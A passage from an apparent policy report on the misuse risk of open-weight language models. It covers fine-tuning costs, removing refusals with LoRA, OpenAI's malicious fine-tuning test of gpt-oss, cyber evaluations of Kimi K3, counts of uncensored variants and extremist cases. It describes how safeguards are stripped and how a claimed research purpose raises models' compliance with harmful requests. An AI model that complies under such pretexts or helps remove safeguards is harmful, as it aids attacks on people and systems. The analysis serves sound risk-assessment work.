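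Two other comparisons support this. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) found that models suited to local hardware did at least as well as frontier models on 71.3% of single questions in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. Single questions are the easiest case for a small model because its mistakes can't compound. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared models on three sizes of hardware. In one version of its scoring, the most energy-efficient reasoning models scored 78 to 84 on a 32 GB gaming card, 85 to 88 on a 96 GB card and 86 to 90 on an eight-chip server. The larger card improved scores a little and the server hardly improved them further, although tests on which many models score close to 90 may be too easy to show the difference.

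### Changing a model

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. In ordinary fine-tuning, each weight needs about 16 bytes: two for the weight itself, two for the latest correction to it, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that keep training stable. A model with 8 billion weights needs 128 GB, four times what the best gaming card has. A model with a trillion weights would need 16,000 GB, the memory of 200 H100s.

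Few people who fine-tune at home do it this way. They freeze the original weights and train a small set of new ones that they add on top. The technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and Lermen and colleagues used it on Llama 2. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers (matrices), and a typical one, $W$, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces it with

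$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has 4,096 rows and only 16 columns, and $A$ has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplied together, they give a matrix the same size as $W$, but they contain only $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 16 = 131{,}072$ numbers, less than 1% as many. The number 16 is the rank, and a lower rank means fewer numbers to train and less freedom in how the model can change.

Only the new weights need the full 16 bytes each. If they amount to 1% of an 8-billion-weight model, they take about 1.3 GB. Adding the frozen weights brings the total to around 17 GB at 16 bits or just over 5 GB at 4 bits, plus some space for the training examples, which fits on a gaming card. At 4 bits, a 70-billion-weight model would need around 46 GB, which fits on one data-centre chip. The frozen weights of a trillion-weight model would take 500 GB at 4 bits, so an attacker would need a server. Because there are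 few new weights, people can share the result as a small file.

Removing refusals no longer takes much skill either. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, says in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. He sells protection against models altered this way, and a $400 laptop would hold only a small one. Many people can skip the step by downloading an uncensored variant, a copy whose refusals someone else has removed.

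Teaching a model a new harmful skill takes more than removing its refusals, which only gives an attacker what the model already knows. If the model knows little about a subject, the attacker has to supply the missing material and train on it for longer, and a small set of added weights may not be enough to learn it. The seven-figure computing budget in Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss had to cover both this training and the removal of refusals.

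### What stays expensive

Good training data is the hardest of these things to get. Mistakes hardly matter in examples that remove refusals, which only have to show the model complying, but examples that teach a skill have to be right, and the people who could write them mostly have the skill already. Computer crime is a partial exception, because a machine can check whether code works, and a model can then learn from its own successful attempts. This doesn't work for laboratory procedures unless someone has a laboratory to test them in.

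An attacker needs somebody who can judge the model's output, because a beginner can't tell correct instructions from plausible ones that contain an error. The problem is worst on the cheapest hardware, which can run only small models, and those make up facts more often. A group with a trained chemist or an experienced programmer gets more out of the same model than one without.

Long-running agents also need a lot of computing power. On one RTX 5090, Muse Glimmer produces about 75 tokens a second, or 6.5 million a day, and an add-on that predicts several tokens at once can triple that. This might be enough for one agent or a few, but a group that wants to run hundreds of agents against different targets needs many more chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases that did not yet include them,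 for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal gang could afford that for a valuable target, but a teenager probably couldn't.

But this kind of cost is falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming drops by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a $1,000 attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later. Part of the decline comes from competition between companies that sell access to models, so someone running their own hardware would not get all of it. Defenders will also have fixed the old weaknesses by then, and an attacker who wants the newest and largest model has to pay its current price.

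### Who can afford it, and who might notice

Anyone who can buy a good gaming computer, including most lone beginners, can run a small model and remove its refusals. Beginners are limited by their lack of expertise, because they can get an answer but often can't judge it or act on it. A mid-tier actor can have the money and some of the expertise. Such a group can own a workstation, rent a server when it needs a larger model, and fine-tune the model. It would struggle to teach a model a specialised skill that none of its members have, but a state can pay to have that done.

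A mid-tier actor can afford to use the largest models by renting hardware. At an illustrative rate of $3 an hour per H100, a server with eight of them costs $576 a day, or about $4,000 a week. Some companies also offer fine-tuning as a paid service. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the American developer Thinking Machines lets customers fine-tune the model on its platform, although anyone can also download the weights and run them on a laptop with 32 GB.

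Anyone who rents computing power leaves a record of their account and payment with the provider, which might also notice something wrong. A provider that hosts the model or runs the fine-tuning can inspect what its customers send, but one that rents out bare servers may see only that a customer is using eight chips around the clock, as an ordinary business might. A group that can do its work with a 27-billion-parameter model on its own gaming card avoids this scrutiny.

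## How dangerous is a model once it no longer refuses?

An attacker who only removes a model's refusals is still limited by the model's existing knowledge and skill. In malicious fine-tuning, the attacker also trains the model to be as capable as possible at a harmful task. Evaluators also do this to estimate the worst an attacker could achieve.

How much the refusals matter depends on the subject. Models refuse many questions about biological weapons, so removing the refusals can expose a good deal of ability. In computer security, attackers and defenders do much of the same work, and unaltered models often help with it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks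 that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried both kinds of tampering in its pre-release study of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had in mind an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure computing budget, which describes one of the wealthier mid-tier actors. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match. They judged the results against the High level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

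For the biology half of the study, OpenAI removed the model's refusals and trained it to solve biology problems and search the web. It then ran four tests. The first required long written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon. The original model scored zero because it refused, while the altered one scored above 20%, OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Another test required finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The altered model scored below 54%, a score that about a fifth of experts reach, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this skill. The other two tests covered practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and troubleshooting of 52 procedures that scientists had used but that could not be found online.

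The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that the company had classed as below High. With its refusals also removed, o3 beat the altered gpt-oss on three of OpenAI's own four biology tests and lost the fourth, on practical know-how, by one point. On four outside tests that SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run, the two models did about equally well on average.

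Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web search, which suggests that the extra training added little knowledge. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets before pre-training. This made no visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction.

The cybersecurity half produced even less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested models on five simulated computer networks, four of them easy, and no model got through any of the five without hints. The original gpt-oss had not refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals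 to remove. Web searches helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches.

An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That may be practical for someone who searches published code for flaws on a private machine, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

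OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. This conclusion and the finding that other open-weight models were nearly as capable supported the decision to release.

OpenAI wanted to publish the model, and it also chose most of the tests, set the threshold and judged the result. Its simulated attack may also have been weaker than a real one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, that their tools were basic, and that more pre-training might have added knowledge. o3 was also not OpenAI's most capable model when the company released gpt-oss. Less than three weeks earlier, it had introduced ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High in biology.

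Open-weight models have since overtaken o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, gpt-oss-120b has 140.8 points, o3 has 147.3, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has 151.6. The index measures general ability, so it doesn't prove that Kimi K2.6 is better at biology. But the result that reassured OpenAI in 2025 is weak evidence about the models people can download now, especially the cyber part, because newer open-weight models get much further in simulated networks.

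### The gap grows with a model's size

OpenAI studied one model. To see how the danger changes with size, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five Llama 3 models at FAR.AI, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. They estimated what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers:

$$E = a \times c$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, and $c$ is the share of dangerous requests the model complies with. The safety gap is $E$ after someone has removed the safeguards minus $E$ before.

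In biology, accuracy $a$ rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. The compliance rate $c$ was typically below 5% for the original models, but it reached as much as 95% after fine-tuning on 51 examples or after a method that involves no training. If the smallest and largest models both complied with 95% of requests, their values of $E$ would be about 0.52 and 0.81. These figures probably understate the difference in knowledge, because random guessing would get 25% of the questions right. The smallest model scored 30 points above that level, and the largest scored 60 points above it.

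With safeguards in place, $E$ was below 0.05 at almost every size. The exception was the 70-billion-weight model, which complied more often than the others even before tampering. A developer who tested only the released versions would have found the largest model about as safe as the smallest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern as size increased. Fine-tuning lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models.

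Dombrowski and colleagues call $E$ a proxy. The questions used to measure $a$ are mostly harmless. A model might know the background to a weapon but be unable to answer a question about making one, and $E$ would then be too high. Size is also a poor guide for comparing models from different years, although larger models still do better on obscure facts.

### How far open-weight models trail

Removing an open-weight model's refusals exposes whatever abilities it has, so the danger depends partly on how far it lags behind closed models. Researchers estimate the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well and counting the months between the two releases. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

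Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag was not shrinking on this measure. The scores are too imprecise to show how many months behind a single model is. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, released eight months before it, and GPT-5.5, released three days after it.

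Public tests may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, estimates that these tests understate the gap with closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that claim. On a well-known public test of programming, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, about 6 points behind GPT-5.5 and 12 behind Claude Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, it scored 41.7%, 36 points behind GPT-5.5 and 19 behind Claude Opus 4.8. The private test may just separate good models more sharply. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, so four months probably underestimates the lag.

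The most direct measurements are in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), another government testing body, published the estimate of four to seven months in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice level to problems that usually require ten years of experience, and models had five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

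The other was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. AISI's internal tests for most of 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months.

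AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A full run of the network attack was also cheaper with them, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5. A low price partly makes up for a low success rate, because an attacker can afford more attempts. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attacker would face both at a well-run company.

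Other estimates are close to AISI's. Lyptus Research put open-weight models' lag in offensive cyber skills at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

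A lag in months can misrepresent the gap between open and closed models, because it measures how long ago closed models were at a given level, not how far they have advanced since. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were unusually large improvements. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers switched off the American companies' filters to measure the models' full ability. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

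| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, average score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| V8 flaws that gave full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 (average) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder suggests that the wide gap comes from how Kimi K3 was trained. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so those answers would contain little about them, and a model trained on the answers would learn less about cyberattacks than about ordinary programming. Both the accusation and the explanation are unproven. If both are right, safeguards on a closed model can also limit what the open-weight models that copy it are able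 to do, and safety spending at the labs would reduce this risk in that way.

### Test scores and what people can do

A high score on a biology test doesn't show that a model can help somebody make anything. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched PhD-holding experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded that level by up to 60%. AISI also found that models had overtaken experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. A beginner might therefore do much better in a laboratory with such a model than without one.

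*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

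The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about uplift in general, because hardly anyone finished. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough calculation from those counts gives a plausible range for the effect of AI of 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the completion rate.

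The trial also used models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026, and it provides no direct evidence about people with training. A skilled person might gain less than a novice because they have less to learn, or more because they can make better use of the advice. Mid-tier actors are more likely than lone beginners to include such a person, so the trial leaves out the users who matter most to this report.

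Cyber tests are closer to real attacks because the model carries out the attack itself, without needing a person to do physical work. The remaining difference is that the test target is simulated. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox narrow that difference because Firefox is widely used software, although the published fixes showed the model where to look for the flaws.

### What a single release adds

OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was strongest on marginal risk in biology. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, three open-weight models that anyone could already download. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical know-how and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 at finding mistakes in procedures. On the long written answers, it showed no statistically significant difference from any of the three. It scored three to five points above DeepSeek-R1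 with web access in SecureBio's tests, which didn't cover the other two.

The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because nobody had maliciously fine-tuned the rival models, and an attacker could have improved them too. However, gpt-oss was clearly ahead of its rivals at troubleshooting unpublished procedures even before any tampering, and that test is probably the closest of the four to the problems that stop people in a real laboratory. Still, keeping gpt-oss private would have denied an attacker rather little.

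The same test is hard to apply to later models in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail. But it graded compliance and detail without checking accuracy, and it tested no version with the refusals removed. Its measure would therefore overstate the danger of a model that answers freely but wrongly, and understate the danger of a knowledgeable model that refuses.

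Kimi K3's results in cybersecurity are clearer and more worrying. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, and finished all 32 in one run out of ten. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before it, had been released only a month earlier and averaged 11 steps. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and the runs are independent, an attacker who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of at least one success, although one success is too few to estimate the rate reliably. AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had given it a way in.

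Four closed models available to the public could also complete the attack, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3 still adds risk, because the closed models' hosts can filter requests and ban accounts. The testers found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not hinder the testing. The model gives a gang without a competent intruder a skill it did not have. If a gang already employs one, the model saves perhaps 20 hours of that person's time on each target and lets the gang attack more targets at once.

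Open-weight models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replies that this is overstated, and says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Papadatos is probably right about the organisations most at risk from mid-tier actors, which tend to have small security teams and old software. Hugging Face, by contrast, had engineers who could start using a new model during an emergency.

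### How small steps add up

Epoch AI's index shows that small increments can compound, as Wallace and colleagues warned. Each model listed below scored higher than the one above it, and anyone could download all of them.

| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (updated version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
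| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

No model improved on the one before it by more than 3.6 points, and the intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily. Each developer could truthfully have said that its model was hard to distinguish from one already available. But the first and last intervals do not overlap. The total rise in under eleven months was 9.4 points, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

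The same thing happened in cybersecurity over roughly the same period. In August 2025, the altered gpt-oss could not get through any of OpenAI's five small networks without hints. By July 2026, an unaltered Kimi K3 could sometimes complete a 32-step attack on a larger network. Capability clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the tests differ.

The marginal-risk argument can still be sound for a single release, and a developer who holds back loses users to one who doesn't. To keep the baseline from moving, a developer could compare its model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as two years earlier, or set a level of ability that no open-weight model should exceed, whatever else is available. OpenAI's High threshold is a limit on ability of this kind, and Wallace and colleagues say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.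 But one company's limit does not bind Moonshot AI or Z.ai, and once any developer has released a model above it, all the others can use the marginal-risk argument.

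## Who are the mid-tier actors, and what have they done so far?

Gangs, extremists and small governments can download these models as easily as anyone else. The public record contains few confirmed cases of such groups using an altered copy to do harm, and the best-documented misuse involves pictures rather than text. Either this kind of misuse is still uncommon, or hardly anyone can detect it.

### Money, skill and aim

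*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, grades attackers by "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers hobbyist hackers and crude, untargeted attacks. OC2 covers professional hackers who work alone and low-priority attempts by capable groups. OC3 includes famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers the standard operations of the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities, such as the intelligence services of large states, and OC5 covers their top-priority operations.

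Mid-tier actors correspond roughly to OC3 and the better-equipped part of OC2. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites RAND's example of an OC2 operation, which is one skilled person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. That is enough to adapt an open-weight model. The computer scientist Stephen Casper says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that removing a model's safeguards or sharpening its harmful abilities costs a few thousand dollars at most. OpenAI allowed for a far higher cost in its worst-case study, so Casper presumably has more modest improvements in mind. A later RAND report, on protecting AI companies' research secrets, warns that small teams or even individuals could use cheap techniques to get more out of a public model than its developer did.

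RAND designed its scale for people trying to steal weights from an AI company. Google DeepMind's safety policy, which Zhang quotes, argues that the low- and medium-resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with biological or chemical weapons probably couldn't carry out an OC3-level theft. That is some reassurance about closed models, but those actors can get an open-weight model without stealing it. Hacking ability is also a poor guide to whether a group can make a poison or run a propaganda campaign.

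RAND places only some of the groups below, so most of the grades are estimates.

| Actor | Money and skill | Main aim | Nearest RAND grade | Mid-tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user | Little of either | Curiosity, fantasy, fraud, occasionally violence | OC1 | No |
| Hobbyist who publishes uncensored variants | A gaming computer and good technical skill | Unrestricted use, reputation | None, since most attack nobody | No |
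| Seller of criminal chatbots | A few thousand dollars, some programming | Profit | OC2 | Yes |
| Fraud or extortion group | Thousands to millions of dollars, several specialists | Profit | OC2–OC3 | Yes |
| Extremist group | From almost nothing to a large budget | Recruitment, violence | OC1–OC3 | If organised |
| Surveillance or influence contractor | A company's budget and professional staff | Fees from governments and firms | OC3 | Yes |
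| Service of a smaller state | A state budget, uneven skill | Espionage, repression, influence | OC3–OC4 | Borderline |

A small state's intelligence service may be unable to train a frontier model, but it can keep an operation going for years and has little to fear from its own police. Some are also well funded. RAND repeats an allegation that North Korea puts the equivalent of $400 million to $800 million into cyber operations, which would place it well beyond the mid-tier. But a service that buys its tools from contractors may have no more technical skill than a good criminal gang.

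Describing actors only by their money and hacking skill leaves out a lot. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang proposes six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money, and how long the actor can keep trying. This scheme distinguishes a terrorist cell with a chemist but no programmer from a fraud gang with several programmers but no chemist, even if they have the same budget. Persistence matters too, because a model that needs hundreds of attempts to succeed is more useful to a group that can wait.

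Developers rarely say in this much detail whom they are worried about. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve companies. One of the most specific came from Magic, an AI company, whose hypothetical attacker was a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. xAI's policy mentions only "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe an attacker for weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two major developers of open-weight models, have published little or nothing of this kind, though they cannot control who uses their models after release.

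### The supply of uncensored variants

Hobbyists remove refusals from models, which saves other users the work. Their motives are often political or practical. The developer of one popular removal tool told NPR, in a report carried by WXXI News, that a very small set of companies decides what AI may say and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever.

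The number of uncensored variants on Hugging Face has grown quickly, but there is no agreed way to count them. NPR reported in May 2026 that the site listed over 6,000 models altered by one method, up from about 600 in 2024. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, used a broader definition and got a much higher number, reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

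| Date | Count on Hugging Face | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models altered by one method | WXXI News |
| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models altered by the same method | WXXI News |
| Late September 2026 | Over 29,000 | Repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | CBS News |
| October 2026 | Over 8,000 | Models listed under one search term | CBS News |
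| October 2026 | 15,000 | Uncensored models found with suitable keywords | Harvard Gazette |

Only the two NPR figures measure the same thing, and they show a tenfold rise in about two years. The three autumn counts date from within a few weeks of one another but differ by a factor of more than three, so they don't show a trend. A repository is an uploaded folder, and one altered model can fill several because people post it in different sizes for different computers. A model labeled as having no safeguards may also still refuse requests.

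Uncensored copies of new models also appear sooner. According to ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, a summary of a WIRED article on Tech Against Terrorism's research, they took more than 24 days to appear on average in 2024 and now take less than three. An uncensored copy of one Alibaba model was online within a day. The Irish Times reports that the removal tool's author told the Financial Times he had stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. A gang that cannot alter a model itself therefore does not have to wait long for an altered copy.

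The same author says that people have used his software to make more than 3,500 variants and have downloaded them 13 million times, an average of about 3,700 downloads per variant. He has an interest in showing that the tool is popular. Downloads also don't equal users. A download may come from an automated program, a person trying a model once, or a person fetching the same file for a second computer, while a criminal group could download a file once and copy it to every member.

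Most people who download these models are probably not criminals, although nobody has surveyed them. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told NPR that models without refusals are useful for catching bad actors and for cybersecurity research, and a terrorism researcher added that police may use them to simulate attacks. Several people on X said they used theirs to make pornography. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face argues that a model without refusals is not necessarily harmful, since refusals also block legitimate work. His company has an interest in saying so, but its own trouble with closed models during the July break-in is a fair example of legitimate work being blocked.

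Nobody knows what fraction of downloads lead to a crime. Thirteen million downloads would lead to 130 crimes if the fraction were one in 100,000, but only about one if it were one in ten million. The download count therefore shows little beyond the fact that uncensored models are easy to get.

### What the public record contains

Sexual images of children are the best-established harm from altered open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove such material online, and later academic research. This is fairly strong evidence because the images circulate, and investigators who find them can study how people made them. But it concerns image models, which are a different technology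 from the language models that might help with hacking or weapons. It is also weak evidence about organised groups, since one person with a graphics card can make these images.

The evidence that people adapt text models for crime is weaker. Casper and colleagues cite research by Simonovich (2025) that identified variants of open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. This shows that somebody thought the variants were worth making, but not how many people used them, whether they worked better than an ordinary uncensored model, or whether anyone lost money as a result. Even evidence that the variants sold well wouldn't settle this, because a seller can profit from customers who never manage to commit a crime.

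One such seller, a self-described National Socialist, had a political motive. The seller gave a persona to a model whose safeguards had been removed and charged $14.88 for access, a price that combines two neo-Nazi number codes. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* says that this chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. CBS News attributes what appear to be the same answers to a different model, an altered Alibaba model that researchers ran on a laptop, so the chatbot's abilities are unclear. The case is still the best documented example of an extremist adapting an open-weight model. Apart from this chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism's October 2026 report found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models it tested.

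Other evidence consists only of online posts. NPR describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. NPR's source is the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit that monitors such groups, and the person may have been boasting. On a cybercrime forum, a user asked for a model that would help make scam calls, and another recommended the popular removal tool. The exchange shows that fraudsters know about the tool, which is unsurprising given its publicity, but not that either user committed fraud with it.

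There is even less public evidence about extortion gangs, surveillance and influence contractors, and the intelligence services of smaller states. No police or threat-intelligence report from 2026 appears to establish that such a group ran an altered model on its own machines during a crime. These actors still have good reasons to try. A contractor that handles secret material may not want to send it to an American company, and an extortion gang would rather not leave its plans on someone else's server.

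A better-funded seller could also give people access to models that their own hardware can't run. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary on Tech Against Terrorism's research, warns that somebody could host a very large, refusal-free model in a country that tolerates it and sell accounts to anyone. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, but a customer of such a service would need only a phone. No such service appears in the public record, and it would be more visible than a model on a private machine because it would have to advertise.

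### Why local use is hard to detect

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed biological misuse of Claude that became known only because the company could see the conversations. If the same people had used a downloaded model, no company would have been able to see or disclose the misuse.

Police can still learn about local use, for example by seizing a laptop with the weights on it or from an accomplice who talks. But investigators who find malicious software on a victim's network usually can't tell which model helped to write it, if any did. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier and include only the cases that led to charges. By that reasoning, the cases known in December 2026 mostly reflect the models and habits of 2025 or before. RAND's evidence on conventional hacking is also incomplete, because some attacks never become public,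 especially those by the most capable attackers.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that $N$ groups have misused a local model, and that each has the same independent chance $d$ of becoming publicly known. The chance that the public hears of none of them is

$$P(\text{no known cases}) = (1-d)^N$$

If $d$ is 50%, five cases are enough to reduce the chance of hearing nothing to about 3%, so silence would be good evidence that misuse is very rare. If $d$ is 2%, there is a 36% chance of hearing nothing even when 50 groups have misused a model, and $N$ has to reach about 150 before that chance falls to 5%. Both values of $d$ are made up. The real value surely varies from crime to crime, and nobody has shown that it is high for local models.

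A lack of known cases is better evidence about some crimes than others. A mass-casualty attack would bring an enormous investigation, and the police would probably find the attacker's computer. No such attack has been traced to a local model, which suggests that there hasn't been one. A lack of known cases is much weaker evidence about fraud, because many victims never learn who cheated them, let alone what software wrote the messages.

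### The case that criminals use something else

There may be few recorded cases because serious criminals don't need altered models. Most of the detailed cases involve ordinary closed models. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) counts more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool served as an operational assistant in terrorism or mass violence. These cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though the deaths might have happened without AI.

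In one of these cases, a car bomb killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. According to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), the plotters' engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research how to build the device. Neither requires a graphics card or any knowledge of model weights. Plotters may also combine AI with ordinary sources such as YouTube, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

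The strongest evidence for this view comes from Nigeria. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, describes interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. They said the group had used major frontier systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its security. AI also played an important part in how the group learned to arm drones. Boko Haram is a mid-tier actor because it is well organised and has money and a violent purpose. Its former members described using closed systems.

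The detection gap explains this case less well than some of the others. Closed models leave records and local ones don't, but here the researcher interviewed people directly instead of relying on a company's logs, so a fighter who had run a local model could have mentioned it. But former members may misremember or exaggerate, and most of what they described happened before uncensored variants became so numerous and easy to make.

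The same article says that the Houthis, who run much of Yemen like a small state, used Claude Code in place of a human engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. The best model available is worth some inconvenience for that kind of work, and for difficult hacking, at which Kimi K3 trails the leading closed models by a wide margin. A gang that wants the extra ability has good reason to steal an account or invent a cover story, even though the company that runs the model might notice.

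A cover story can be as simple as claiming to do research. Tech Against Terrorism put nearly 2,500 prompts to 27 models, each a single question with no follow-up. When the researchers changed the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research and kept the technical content the same, the models complied with 42% of requests, up from 17%. According to ENTER.CO, claiming to be a researcher made an answer almost nine times as likely in the October edition, which ranked 134 models, although the models still answered only 16.9% of the time.

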